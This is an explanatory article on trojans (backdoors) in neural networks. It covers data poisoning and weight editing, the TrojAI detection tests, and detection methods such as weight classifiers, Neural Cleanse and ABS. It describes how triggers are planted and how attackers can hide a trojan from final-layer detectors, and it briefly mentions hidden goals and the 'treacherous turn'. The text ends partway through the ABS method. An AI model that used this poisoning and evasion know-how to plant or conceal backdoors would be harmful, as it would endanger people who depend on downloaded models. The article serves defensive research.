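# Weight and trigger signatures in trojan detection: what benchmark scores show about inserted and hidden behaviour

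## How trojans are inserted and how detectors are tested

A trojan, or backdoor, is a behaviour that someone plants in a neural network and that stays dormant until a chosen input pattern, the trigger, appears. A road-sign classifier with a trojan might read ordinary signs correctly but read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign carries a certain sticker. The output the attacker wants, here "speed limit", is the target. Trojans are a risk because many users pay a cloud service to train their network, or download a finished model and adapt it. They receive a file of millions of numbers, the weights, which nobody can read as a programmer reads source code.

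Detection competitions have produced many scores, nearly all of which measure how well detectors can tell whether somebody tampered with a model, rather than how well they can tell what the model will do as a result and to what end.

### Planting a trojan through the training data

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, set out the method that much later work follows. In their scenario, the attacker trains the network and hands it to the user, who accepts it if it is accurate enough on held-out images. The attacker therefore has to add the trojan without spoiling the network's ordinary behaviour.

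Their simplest case uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They copied randomly chosen training images and brightened a single pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner of each copy, where the original images are always dark. Then they gave the copies false labels. In one version, each altered digit got the label of the next digit up, so an altered 3 was labelled 4. They added the copies to the training set and trained a standard network on the mixture. This method is called data poisoning. It works through ordinary training because the network can only match the labels on both the original 3 and the altered 3 by responding to the bright pixels.

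The resulting network misread 0.48% of clean digits, against 0.50% for a network trained without the attack. It gave the attacker's label on all but 0.56% of stamped digits. Researchers usually report this as the attack success rate (ASR), the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the target label, which here is above 99%. The attack still worked when stamped copies made up only 10% of the training data, and later attacks have needed far less.

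Gu and colleagues ran a more realistic test with road signs. They pasted a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, onto photographs of US stop signs and relabelled them as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs fell from 90.0% to 89.3%, and the network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a square as speed-limit signs. When they stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by more than the average, from 88.3% to 82.9%, and to 76.3% in a version that used a picture of a bomb as the trigger. A user might have noticed this drop by comparing the network with an honestly trained version, but a user who had that version would not need the outsourced one. Testing on held-back images cannot expose the trojan itself, because none of those images contains the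 trigger.

The trojan left traces inside the networks. In the digit networks, some first-layer filters responded specifically to the stamp. In the road-sign networks, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last layer that extracts visual features) fired only when the trigger was present. But Gu and colleagues already knew the trigger, so they could compare the network's activity with and without it.

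Attackers most often insert trojans by poisoning training data, but they can also edit a model's weights directly. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) describes one such method, BadEdit, which rewrites selected weights of a language model. It needs 15 clean samples and their poisoned counterparts, and its attack success rate (ASR) is often near 100%.

### What the inspector has to work with

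*The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), an account of a 2022 competition, gives the standard form of the detection task. A detector takes a network and returns a score for how likely it is to contain a trojan. The detector may use clean examples of the kind of data the network was trained on, but it gets no inputs containing the trigger, since only the attacker knows the trigger. Developers can usually practise on other networks labelled clean or trojaned. In the version of the task that concerns a buyer of models, the detector also has no access to the poisoned training data.

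Most detectors use either weight analysis or trigger inversion. Weight analysis examines a model's parameters without running the model. A typical detector of this kind computes statistics of each layer's weights and feeds them to a classifier trained on labelled models to recognise values associated with tampering. Trigger inversion runs the model and uses an optimiser to adjust an input pattern until it pushes the model towards a suspected target. A small pattern that does this reliably on many inputs is a candidate trigger.

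Networks without trojans can also fail in regular ways. A badly trained network may consistently confuse two classes. Any network is vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker adjusts after training to cause an error, and ordinary training can leave trigger-like weaknesses that nobody planted (natural trojans). Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout their programme. Their test team responded by training its models to be as accurate and as robust to adversarial examples as was reasonable. This makes the test of trojan detection fairer, but it probably also makes the clean models less prone to these failures than many that a buyer would encounter.

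### How TrojAI ran its tests

That programme, TrojAI, produced the largest body of evidence on the subject. It was run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. According to IARPA's *TrojAI* page, IARPA presented the programme to possible contractors on 26 February 2019 and published its call for proposals that May. Work began in 2020. IARPA first planned for two years (IARPA, *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, 2024), but in 2022 it extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to removing trojans as well as detecting them. The final report is dated 23 January 2026. The contractors ARM, the International Computer Science Institute, Peraton and SRI International led the teams that built detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran the tests and worked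 with three other laboratories on the models.

The programme ran in rounds, each with its own set of models. For Round 1, documented in NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, the test team trained networks of three common designs to sort invented traffic signs into five classes. Half of the networks had a trojan, triggered by a single-colour polygon on the face of the sign. The team varied the polygon's size (around 6% or 20% of the sign's area) and the share of the target class's images they poisoned (around 10% or 50%). Neither factor, nor the network's design, correlated strongly with how well detectors did. NIST released 1,000 of these models, labelled to show which had trojans, and kept 100 for the test and 100 as a holdout. Because of a software bug, two of the 100 test models were labelled "poisoned" but had no trojan.

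Later image rounds used more selective triggers. Some worked only on one class of sign, and the team put the same polygon on other classes with correct labels so that the network had to learn the combination of polygon and class. Others worked only in one position or one colour. A few were photo filters that tinted the whole picture, which makes any detector that searches for a compact patch less effective. Meanwhile, the programme moved through other domains, which NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists. The model counts below come from Reese and colleagues and include the rounds on trojan removal.

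| Domain | First round | Models | One trigger and its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June 2020 | 6,790 | A polygon on a traffic sign; the wrong class of sign |
| Text classification, name recognition, question answering | March 2021 | 6,882 | A word or short phrase; a wrong answer |
| Object detection | July 2022 | 918 | A patch on one zebra; the model misses that zebra |
| Malware and network traffic | December 2022 | 2,568 | Extra bytes in a Windows program; the wrong packing tool |
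| Reinforcement learning (agents that learn from reward) | July 2023 | 1,912 | A cross of lava squares in view; the agent walks into the lava |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 194 | A fixed phrase; a correct answer that slides into an advertisement |

The total is 19,264 models, about half of them trojaned. Large language models make up 1% of it. Where it could, the team trained each model from scratch, so that no two had similar weights. That was too expensive for language models, so the team fine-tuned public ones. An inspector who has the public original can subtract its weights from those of the fine-tuned model and study the difference, which Reese and colleagues say makes detection significantly easier.

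Contractors could not see the test models. Each team packed its detector into a software container and sent it to NIST, whose server ran it. Under the rules on NIST's *Submission* page, the container runs on a virtual machine with no network connection. The server calls it once for each model, and it must write out a single probability that the model is trojaned. If it writes nothing, the server enters 0.5. NIST suppresses the container's logs during the real test to avoid leaking information about the hidden models. In the first four rounds, the detector received a few clean example images per class alongside each model. By Round 10, the material it received included the original clean dataset and all the round's training models.

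This arrangement deliberately prevents a human expert from examining each model by hand. Teams could still adjust their detectors to the test scores, since they could submit roughly every 12 hours. NIST used holdout models to check for this, and in Round 1 it ran them only against detectors that had already passed on the test models. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) reports that two of the four teams then missed the pass mark, though with only 100 models some of that may be noise.

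### From cross-entropy to AUROC

The pass mark was a cross-entropy below 0.3465. Cross-entropy penalises a probability more the further it is from the truth. If a detector gives a model probability p of being trojaned, the penalty is −ln p when the model is trojaned and −ln(1 − p) when it is clean. The score is the average penalty over all models. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.693, so passing required less than half that loss.

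Cross-entropy loss depends on both how well a detector separates clean models from trojaned ones and how well calibrated its probabilities are. Giving a clean model a 0.9 probability of being trojaned produces a loss of 2.3, while a probability of 0.999 produces 6.9, although the classification is equally wrong. Early detectors often classified models correctly at a threshold of 0.5, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Teams therefore worked hard on calibration and learned to clip their outputs away from 0 and 1. The programme eventually made AUROC its main measure instead.

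AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen trojaned model above a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose a detector gives three trojaned models the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three clean models 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The detector ranks eight of the nine possible trojaned-clean pairs correctly, missing only the pair with the trojaned model at 0.4 and the clean model at 0.6. The AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89.

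Dividing all six scores by ten leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged but raises the cross-entropy from 0.44 to 1.38. A user who rejects models scoring above 0.5 would then accept all three trojaned ones. A high AUROC therefore shows that a workable threshold may exist, but not where to set it. AUROC also doesn't account for how rare trojans are. Half the models in TrojAI had one, whereas nearly all models in a public library are presumably clean. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, such a library would produce 50 false alarms for every 1,000 clean models.

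Small test sets also make the AUROC coarse. The first language-model round had 12 test models. If half were trojaned, there were 36 pairs of one trojaned and one clean model, and each pair moved the AUROC by almost 0.03. More broadly, NIST warns in *Results* that its leaderboard scores hold for the dataset in question and do not indicate a detector's general quality.

### Four things an inspector may achieve

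TrojAI's detection server asked for one probability per model, and a probability can only flag a model. There is more that one might want to know, and on the road-sign example it comes to this:

1. Flag the model: it probably contains a trojan.
2. Recover the trigger: it is a yellow square near the bottom of the sign. Some other pattern that happens to cause the same error does not count.
3. State the planted behaviour: stop signs with the square come out as speed limits.
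4. Explain the goal behind it: what the behaviour is for, and what else to expect from whoever, or whatever, has that goal.

Flagging a trojaned model, naming its target label and locating its trigger patch are different tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the next. For example, a classifier that reads weights can flag a model without giving any hint of the trigger. Mazeika and colleagues ran a separate contest for each task. One reason they gave for the last two was wanting to understand "the attacker's intentions", but no contest scored entrants on identifying those intentions.

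It is hard to see how the road-sign trojan could have arisen without someone planting it. The goal belongs to the person who poisoned the data, and the network has only learned to associate a yellow square with a label. A hidden goal would be different, because it would be the model's own undisclosed objective and would shape its behaviour in many situations, with or without a trigger. TrojAI's test team tried once to produce something like this, using simple environments that rewarded an agent for a "treacherous turn", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an AI behaving well until its overseers can no longer stop it. Reese and colleagues report that no such turn arose from training. The team could easily produce the behaviour by planting it with poisoned data or examples to imitate.

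## Classifying a model from its weights

Weight analysis is mostly ordinary supervised learning in which each training example is a whole network. It produces a meta-classifier, a model that classifies other models as clean or trojaned.

The developer first collects labelled networks with and without trojans. TrojAI gave its contractors these, but anyone else has to train them, which Reese and colleagues name as one of the method's main drawbacks. Next, the developer turns each network into a list of numbers, called its features. The lists must all have the same length, and each position must mean the same thing for every network, which is hard to achieve. A standard algorithm, such as logistic regression or a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), then learns to tell the two groups of lists apart. Finally, the developer tests the resulting classifier on labelled networks that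 were not used to train it.

A classifier based on weights needs to be tested on networks that were not used to build it, because networks have so many weights. Suppose ten clean and ten trojaned networks have ten million weights each, and no weight has anything to do with trojans. The chance that a given weight is higher in all ten networks of one group than in all ten of the other is about 1 in 92,000. Around 100 of the ten million weights would therefore separate the two groups perfectly by chance, and they would not help classify a new network.

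### What to measure

A layer's weights form a matrix A, which maps the layer's inputs to its outputs. Most features summarise either the individual weights w₁ to w_N or the singular values s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … of A. The singular values measure how strongly the layer amplifies its input along each of a set of perpendicular directions.

| Feature | Formula | What it could pick up |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | μ = (1/N) Σ wᵢ | A general push towards one output |
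| Standard deviation | σ = √((1/N) Σ (wᵢ − μ)²) | Weights spread wider by the conflict between trigger and ordinary features |
| Skewness, kurtosis | (1/N) Σ ((wᵢ − μ)/σ)³, and the same with the fourth power | A few extreme weights, on one side or on both |
| L1 norm | Σ abs(wᵢ) | Many small changes that add up |
| Frobenius norm | ‖A‖ = √(Σ wᵢ²) = √(Σ sₖ²) | A few large changes, which squaring magnifies |
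| Nuclear norm | Σ sₖ | Extra strength in many directions at once |
| Largest singular values | s₁, s₂, … | A direction to which the layer responds unusually strongly |
| Stable rank | ‖A‖² / s₁² | One such direction outweighing the rest |
| Histogram | Share of weights in each of, say, 100 bins | Lumps and gaps that the other numbers miss |

A layer's stable rank is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of those squares. A layer with four singular values, all equal to 2, has a stable rank of 16/4 = 4. If poisoned training adds one direction with a singular value of 6, the stable rank drops to (36 + 16)/36, or about 1.4.

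The International Computer Science Institute (ICSI), one of TrojAI's contractors, computed features like these both for whole layers and for single channels of a layer. Whole-layer features are more compact, but averaging over a layer can hide a change confined to one channel. In image networks, the weights come in four-dimensional blocks that the developer has to flatten into a matrix, and the choice of how to flatten them can change the singular values but not the moments.

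The reasons for trying a feature, given in the table's right-hand column, can be wrong. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the most natural one, that a trojaned network should have larger norms because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. They plotted the average Frobenius norm of clean and trojaned ResNets, a common network design, from TrojAI's round 11. The two distributions overlapped so heavily that the average norm classified models no better than chance. But a random forest given the norm of each tensor separately (a tensor is one block of parameters, such as a layer's weights or its biases) classified 64% of held-out models correctly. The norms therefore contain some information about the poisoning, but not because trojaned networks have larger norms overall.

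### The order of hidden units

Features like these also have the advantage of not depending on the order of a network's hidden units. Each hidden unit has a row of incoming weights in one layer and a column of outgoing weights in the next. In a network with two hidden units, swapping the two rows and the two matching columns moves the weights but leaves the network's function exactly the same. A layer of 100 units has 100! such arrangements, and training from random starting weights is equally likely to end in any of them. Weight number 5,000 in one network therefore need not correspond to weight number 5,000 in another. An attacker could also shuffle the units on purpose.

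Moments, norms, histograms and singular values stay the same under any such shuffle. The SRI International team worked out how much room this requirement leaves. A general second-order function of three numbers has 13 coefficients. If its value must not depend on the order of the numbers, only four free coefficients remain, and the function reduces to

f = a + b Σxᵢ + (c₀ − c₁) Σxᵢ² + c₁ (Σxᵢ)².

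Up to second order, a classifier that treats the weights as an unordered list can use only their sum and sum of squares. For a list of fixed length, these give the same information as the mean and variance, the two simplest statistics in the table, so the classifier can't do better than those two. Any improvement has to come from higher-order terms or from tracking which weights share a row or column.

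SRI built networks that take whole weight matrices as input and ignore the order of rows and columns. On round 12, which involved malware detectors, they reached an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for SRI's own histogram-based classifier. For ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights, however, the intermediate results did not fit into a graphics card's 24 gigabytes of memory. ICSI's plain statistics reached 0.99 on the same round, so a high score doesn't seem to have depended on a more sophisticated method.

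Sorting is a remedy that takes much less computation. Huster and colleagues flatten a tensor into a list and sort its values from smallest to largest, so position 500 always holds the 500th-smallest weight. The sorted list is like a histogram with extremely fine bins. It keeps every value but loses each one's position in the tensor.

### A linear classifier on the weights themselves

Huster and colleagues, most of whom worked at the contractor Peraton, wanted to know whether one could do without clever features. If every weight is a coordinate, each network is a point in a space of millions of dimensions. Can a flat boundary separate the clean points from the trojaned ones? They trained a separate classifier for each network design, as follows:

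1. Subtract the reference model. In most TrojAI rounds, this is the public model from which the test team fine-tuned all the models of one design.
2. Normalise. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its values.
3. Sort each tensor, if the models started from random weights. The basic version of the method omits this.
4. Choose 25 tensors. Fit a classifier to each tensor alone, measure its AUROC on training models set aside for the purpose, and keep the 25 best. Otherwise a table of 20 million word-embedding weights could crowd out a layer of 64 weights that is more informative.
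5. Choose 1,000 weights from those tensors. Score each weight by |AUROC − 0.5|, since a weight that is reliably lower in trojaned models is as useful as one that is reliably higher.
6. Fit a logistic regression. It multiplies each chosen weight xₖ by a coefficient cₖ, adds the products and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^−(Σcₖxₖ + b)).

The subtraction in step 1 helps only because of step 2. On its own, it moves every point by the same amount, and any flat boundary can be moved with the points and work just as well. Once the shared weights are gone, the standard deviation measures how far fine-tuning moved a tensor, and dividing by it in step 2 leaves the pattern of the change. Without a reference model, the AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.90 on round 10 and from 0.97 to 0.90 on round 15.

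The table compares this method with ICSI's, which fed weight statistics to standard classifiers such as random forests. The last column shows the best competing leaderboard entry that Huster and colleagues found. All figures are AUROCs, and a dash means the source has no figure.

| Round | Task of the models | ICSI statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
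| 11 | Image classification | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

These results are impressive for methods that never run the suspect network. ICSI's pipeline also took only 9 to 50 minutes to process all the models in a typical round.

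Round 13 is the exception. Its training and test models came from different distributions and had different triggers. The linear classifier did no better than guessing, and because it gave confident wrong answers, its cross-entropy was 1.14, well above the 0.693 that a detector gets by always answering 0.5. ICSI used 34 hours of computing on the round and scored 0.75. The only entry above 0.8 used a form of trigger inversion, which searches each suspect model from scratch. On round 18, ICSI's cross-entropy was 0.97, which is also worse than always answering 0.5.

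### When sorting helps and when it hurts

Sorting improved detection on some collections of models and worsened it on another. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, it raised the AUROC from 0.54 to 0.87 on the MNIST digit networks and from 0.44 to 0.90 on the traffic-sign networks. Both sets of networks were trained from random weights. On the ResNets of TrojAI's round 11, sorting lowered the AUROC from 1.0 to 0.80.

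Huster and colleagues attribute this to how the networks were initialized. Random initialization puts the hidden units in arbitrary order, so weights can be compared across networks only after sorting. The round 11 networks, however, all began as copies of one pretrained model. Fine-tuning probably leaves most units in their original roles, so weight number 5,000 would play much the same role in every copy, and sorting would discard that correspondence.

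The explanation is good, but two of their own results fit it badly. The reinforcement-learning agents of rounds 14 and 16 also started from random weights, yet the unsorted classifier scored 1.00 and 0.89 on them. Perhaps the useful weights there were in positions with a fixed order, such as the biases on the agent's possible actions. On the round 11 leaderboard, the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99. The drop to 0.80 comes from a separate comparison by network design, so sorting may do less damage than that drop suggests.

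In a controlled experiment, Huster and colleagues trained 400 small networks from scratch on pictures of clothing, with either a checkerboard or a watermark as the trigger. They trained the detector on one trigger and tested it on the other. The AUROC was between 0.83 and 1.0 with sorting, and between 0.45 and 0.63 without it. The method can therefore still work when only the trigger changes, which makes the round 13 results harder to explain.

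A more practical obstacle is that the method generally needs about 50 labelled models per network design. Round 9 provided about 23 for each combination of design and language task, and many of the resulting classifiers were poor. With the round's test models added to the training set, the classifiers averaged 0.77. Detection also tends to get harder as networks grow.

### An outlying row in the final layer

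In *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021) looked for a trace of a trojan that an inspector could find in a single network, without a labelled set of other networks for comparison.

The final layer of an image classifier has one row of weights, Wᵢ, for each class i. It receives a list of features z from the layer before, and the score for class i is the product Wᵢ·z. In most networks the features cannot be negative, because the previous layer replaces negative values with zero. Each training image changes the row by

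Wᵢ ← Wᵢ + η(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)z,

where η is the step size, yᵢ is 1 if the image's label is i and 0 otherwise, and ŷᵢ is the network's current probability for class i. The bracket is positive only when the label is i. A row therefore grows on images of its own class and shrinks on all the others.

Poisoning upsets this balance for the target class. Stamped images from every class now carry the target's label but keep their original features. Training therefore increases the target row's weights on the features of all the classes, while it increases each other row's weights only on the features of its own class. The target row's weights should therefore have an unusually large sum.

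To decide what counts as unusual, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, a standard test for a single outlier in a small sample. It divides the gap between the largest value and its nearest neighbour by the range of the whole sample. Suppose a network with four classes has row sums of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 4.0. Then

Q = (4.0 − 1.3)/(4.0 − 1.1) = 2.7/2.9 = 0.93.

For four values, the critical value is 0.765 at 90% confidence and 0.926 at 99%, so the fourth class is narrowly an outlier even at 99%. Fields and colleagues use row averages instead of sums, which give the same Q because all rows have the same length. If the largest sum were 1.6 instead of 4.0, Q would be 0.6 and the network would not be flagged.

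Q is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how large the differences are. Sums of 1.10, 1.11, 1.12 and 1.40 also give 0.93, although the last class stands out far less in absolute terms. The test also looks for exactly one outlier, so if a network had two targets and sums of 1.1, 1.2, 3.9 and 4.0, Q would be only 0.03. Gu and colleagues' digit trojan, which turned each digit into the next, has no single target row to find.

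On 174 trojaned and 502 clean TrojAI models, the test did very well against polygon triggers, missing 2% of the trojaned models and flagging 3.8% of the clean ones at a threshold of 0.38. However, that threshold came from looking at labelled models. With eight classes, the statistical tables give a threshold of 0.468 for 90% confidence. Results for photo-filter triggers are less clear because the paper's text gives 2% missed at a false-positive rate of 9%, while its table of error rates gives 16.3% missed at the same rate. The table's figure is more plausible, since more of the filter models had low values of Q.

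The method also failed on a network that estimated people's ages. The target row was higher than in a clean counterpart and the other rows were lower, as the theory predicts, but the target row had started so low that it still did not stand out. Fields and colleagues also showed that an attacker can hide the outlier by penalising it during training. This lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points and attack success by less than one point, but it created a different anomaly by shifting a large group of weights to nearly the same small negative value.

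Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, tested the row average much more broadly, on 1,200 trojaned and 210 clean image classifiers of 12 designs. Even with the threshold tuned for each combination of design and dataset, it detected only 64.08% of the trojaned models and flagged 11.43% of the clean ones.

Their explanation starts from what the trigger does to the features. If it adds a change δ to the features f(x) of a clean image, the trojan works when, for every other class j,

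(w_t − w_j)·f(x) + (w_t − w_j)·δ + (b_t − b_j) ≥ Δ,

where w_t and b_t are the target's row and bias, and Δ is the margin by which the target has to win. Training can satisfy this by raising the whole target row, which shows up in the sum. But it can also adjust just the few weights that line up with δ, or raise the bias, and then the sum hardly moves. Which of these happens depends on the trigger and the network's design.

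Yu and colleagues therefore computed 62 indicators from the final layer, including the variance and norms of each row, its bias and its angle to the other rows. Using the best set of indicators for each model design and dataset, they caught 97.17% of the trojaned models with 0.95% false positives, in about a millisecond per model. To choose the indicators and thresholds, they needed another 160 clean and 864 trojaned models, whereas Fields and colleagues had not needed labelled models. A variant that looks for outliers in a batch of mostly clean models needs no labels, and it found 17 of 18 trojaned models among the CIFAR-10 networks (classifiers of small photographs) with no false alarms.

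All of this assumes the trojan changes the final layer. When Yu and colleagues froze that layer at its clean values and planted the trojan in the earlier ones, their detector detected only 11.7% of the CIFAR-10 networks and 2.5% of the traffic-sign networks. The attack success rate fell by eight or nine percentage points, which many attackers would presumably accept.

### Classifying a model from its outputs

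When an inspector can't get a model's weights, for instance because a company sells access to the model but doesn't release them, a meta-classifier can use the model's outputs on a few chosen inputs instead. This requires running the model, so it isn't weight analysis, but the meta-classifier is trained in much the same way.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, call their version MNTD. They train 2,048 clean and 2,048 trojaned practice networks on a small dataset of their own. To get a wide variety of trojans, they draw each one at random from a recipe that turns a clean input x into

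x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)t + αx).

Here m marks the area the trigger covers, t is its pattern and α is its transparency. The target class and the share of poisoned data also vary between practice networks. Each practice network then receives the same ten inputs and, with ten classes, produces 100 output probabilities. A small neural network uses these probabilities to classify the practice network as clean or trojaned.

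The ten inputs begin as random noise. During training, the optimiser adjusts them together with the classifier, passing gradients back through the practice networks, to bring out differences between clean and trojaned networks. At test time, the inspector feeds the ten finished inputs to the suspect model. The average AUROC across images, speech, electricity readings and film reviews was above 0.97, with film reviews the weakest at 0.89. The method worked even though the clean practice networks for CIFAR-10 were only 39% accurate, against 61% for the models under inspection. Including trojaned networks in training mattered more than accuracy. When Xu and colleagues trained on clean networks alone, the AUROC for small triggers on digits fell from 0.998 to 0.616, and for film reviews it was no better than guessing.

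*Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2019) applied much the same idea to image networks, with a simpler classifier and a penalty that keeps the input patterns smooth. Ten patterns gave an AUROC of 1.00 on digits and on CIFAR-10, and between 0.90 and 0.96 on two designs of traffic-sign network. None of the triggers in these tests had appeared in the training networks. Ten images of random noise gave only 0.54 and 0.58 on the traffic-sign networks, so most of the performance there comes from tuning the patterns.

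Using outputs avoids the problem of matching hidden units across networks, because the tenth output is the tenth class in every network trained on the same task. Output-based detectors also transfer more easily between network designs. The patterns that Kolouri and colleagues tuned on one family of networks still worked on another, with some loss, whereas the linear weight classifier must be retrained for each design. Weight-based and output-based detectors both need a large collection of labelled networks, and MNTD and the litmus patterns will miss any trojan that leaves the outputs on the ten test inputs unchanged.

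### What the inspector gets

A 0.97 probability that a network contains a trojan is good reason not to install it, provided that the network resembles the ones the classifier trained on. But the probability doesn't show what the trigger or target is, or why the classifier flagged the network. Reese and colleagues list this as a weakness of weight analysis because it makes tampering hard to prove.

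The final-layer methods do somewhat better because the outlying row also indicates a suspected target class. The tuned inputs of the query-based methods are not recovered triggers, though they can look like them. The inspector feeds the same litmus patterns to every suspect model, and Kolouri and colleagues suspect that each pattern comes to combine features of many triggers.

Inspecting the classifier does not help much either. The linear version assigns a coefficient to each of 1,000 weights, and sorting removes even their location. The training procedure only requires those weights to differ between the two labelled groups. Any regular side effect of poisoned training could produce such a difference, so the weights need not carry out the trojan. For this reason, Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then running trigger inversion on the models it flags.

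## Reconstructing a trigger from an image or text classifier

An inspector can learn more from trigger inversion than from a weight classifier. A successful search produces an input pattern and a target label, and anyone can check the result by adding the pattern to fresh inputs and counting how many change to that label. In the road-sign example, the result would be something like a yellow square and the label "speed limit". The basic method requires only the suspect model, some clean inputs and a good deal of computing time, without a labelled collection of other models.

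### Neural Cleanse

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, set out the algorithm on which most later methods build. They describe a candidate trigger with two grids of numbers. The pattern t holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there. Stamping the candidate on a clean image x gives

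x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t.

A real sticker would have a mask of only 0s and 1s, but the values in between let an optimiser change the mask in small steps. For a suspected target c, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise, over the clean images,

L(f(x′), c) + λ·Σm.

The first term is the cross-entropy between the model's output f(x′) and the label c, which is small when the model classifies stamped images as c. The second is the size of the mask, which equals the number of covered pixels when every mask value is 0 or 1. The weight λ sets how much the mask size counts. If λ is too large, the search produces tiny patches that don't work, and if it is too small, the patches work but cover much of the image. The algorithm adjusts λ as it runs so that more than 99% of the stamped images are classified as c.

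Since the inspector doesn't know the target, the algorithm repeats this search for every label. A network with ten classes yields ten masks, and the last step is to see whether one of them is unusually small. Suppose their sizes are 60, 62, 58, 65, 61, 59, 63, 64, 60 and 12. The median is 60.5. The distances from the median range from 0.5 to 48.5, and the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation, is 2. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal curve. The anomaly index of the last label is then

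(60.5 − 12)/(1.4826 × 2) = 48.5/2.965 = 16.4.

The threshold is 2, so the algorithm flags the label as a target. It ignores outliers on the large side.

The test uses medians because one extreme value hardly moves them. The ordinary standard deviation of these ten sizes is about 15, mostly because of the 12, so the last label would be only 3 standard deviations from the mean. But the test can also flag a label whose mask is only a tenth smaller than usual, simply because the other masks are close in size. If the last mask had a size of 54, the median absolute deviation would still be 2 and the index would be 2.2, enough to flag the label.

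### Why a planted shortcut gives a small mask

A trigger that works on images of every class is itself a solution to the search. The smallest solution therefore can't be larger than the trigger. If the attacker used a square of 16 pixels, a good optimiser should find a mask of 16 or less for the target label. For any other label, nobody has trained the network to accept such a shortcut, so a patch has to outweigh whatever each image really shows. That usually takes more pixels:

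smallest patch for the target ≤ trigger ≪ smallest patch for any other label.

The first inequality follows from what a trigger is, but the second is an assumption about attackers and networks. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) points out that Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch, a single patch that causes errors on many images even in a clean network. The method works only if such patches are large in clean networks and planted triggers are small.

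A small solution could still be hard to find, but researchers at Indiana University who worked on TrojAI observed that a trojaned model's output often changes slowly around triggered inputs. A rough approximation of the trigger therefore probably has some effect, which gives the optimiser a direction to follow.

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested the algorithm on six trojaned networks, which recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. In the four networks poisoned with a white square, the recovered pattern appeared in the right place but was smaller than the original, at 12 pixels instead of 16 for digits and 171 instead of 576 for one set of faces. The other two networks came from a team that had designed its triggers to excite particular neurons. The patterns recovered from these networks differed from the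 originals in appearance and position and were far smaller (311 pixels against 3,481 in one case), but they caused the same error.

In a network that recognised 1,283 people, the test flagged the true target and 23 other labels. The 23 extra labels aren't surprising, because a threshold of 2 would flag about 29 clean labels by chance if mask sizes followed a normal curve. However, the test raised no false alarms on the clean version of the network.

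The assumption about size fails for large triggers. On traffic signs of 32 by 32 pixels, the target label no longer stood out once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for digits but 39% for the network with 1,283 faces, where patches for clean labels are larger. The outlier test also needs most labels to be clean. It became unreliable when more than eight of the 43 traffic-sign labels were targets, although the searches still recovered the right triggers.

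Researchers still use Neural Cleanse as a test. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), which presents a new attack on image encoders, runs a version with 300 optimisation steps per class and an added penalty on ragged masks. It then ranks the classes by median absolute deviation, much as the original Neural Cleanse did.

### ABS: starting from the neurons

The optimiser sometimes finds the wrong pattern. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, trained a classifier of small photographs to label anything with a yellow rectangle as an airplane. Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle from 60% of random starting points and something like a wing from the other 40%. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a similar case in which the recovered "trigger" resembles a whole airplane. Such a pattern pushes images towards the target label, but it is not necessarily smaller than the patterns for other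 labels, so the outlier test can miss the target.

ABS, short for artificial brain stimulation, uses the inside of the network to guide the search. Its premise is that poisoned training makes at least one neuron respond to the trigger, and that this neuron raises the target's score whatever else is in the image. The method has five steps:

1. Run the network on one clean image per class and record the activation of every neuron.
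2. Take one neuron, hold the rest of its layer fixed, and vary its activation. Record how the score of each label responds.
3. Score the neuron by how consistently it favours a single label, and keep the ten best neurons.
4. For each of these, search for a small mask and pattern that excite the neuron while disturbing the rest of its layer as little as possible.
5. Stamp the result on images kept aside, and count how many change to the suspected target.

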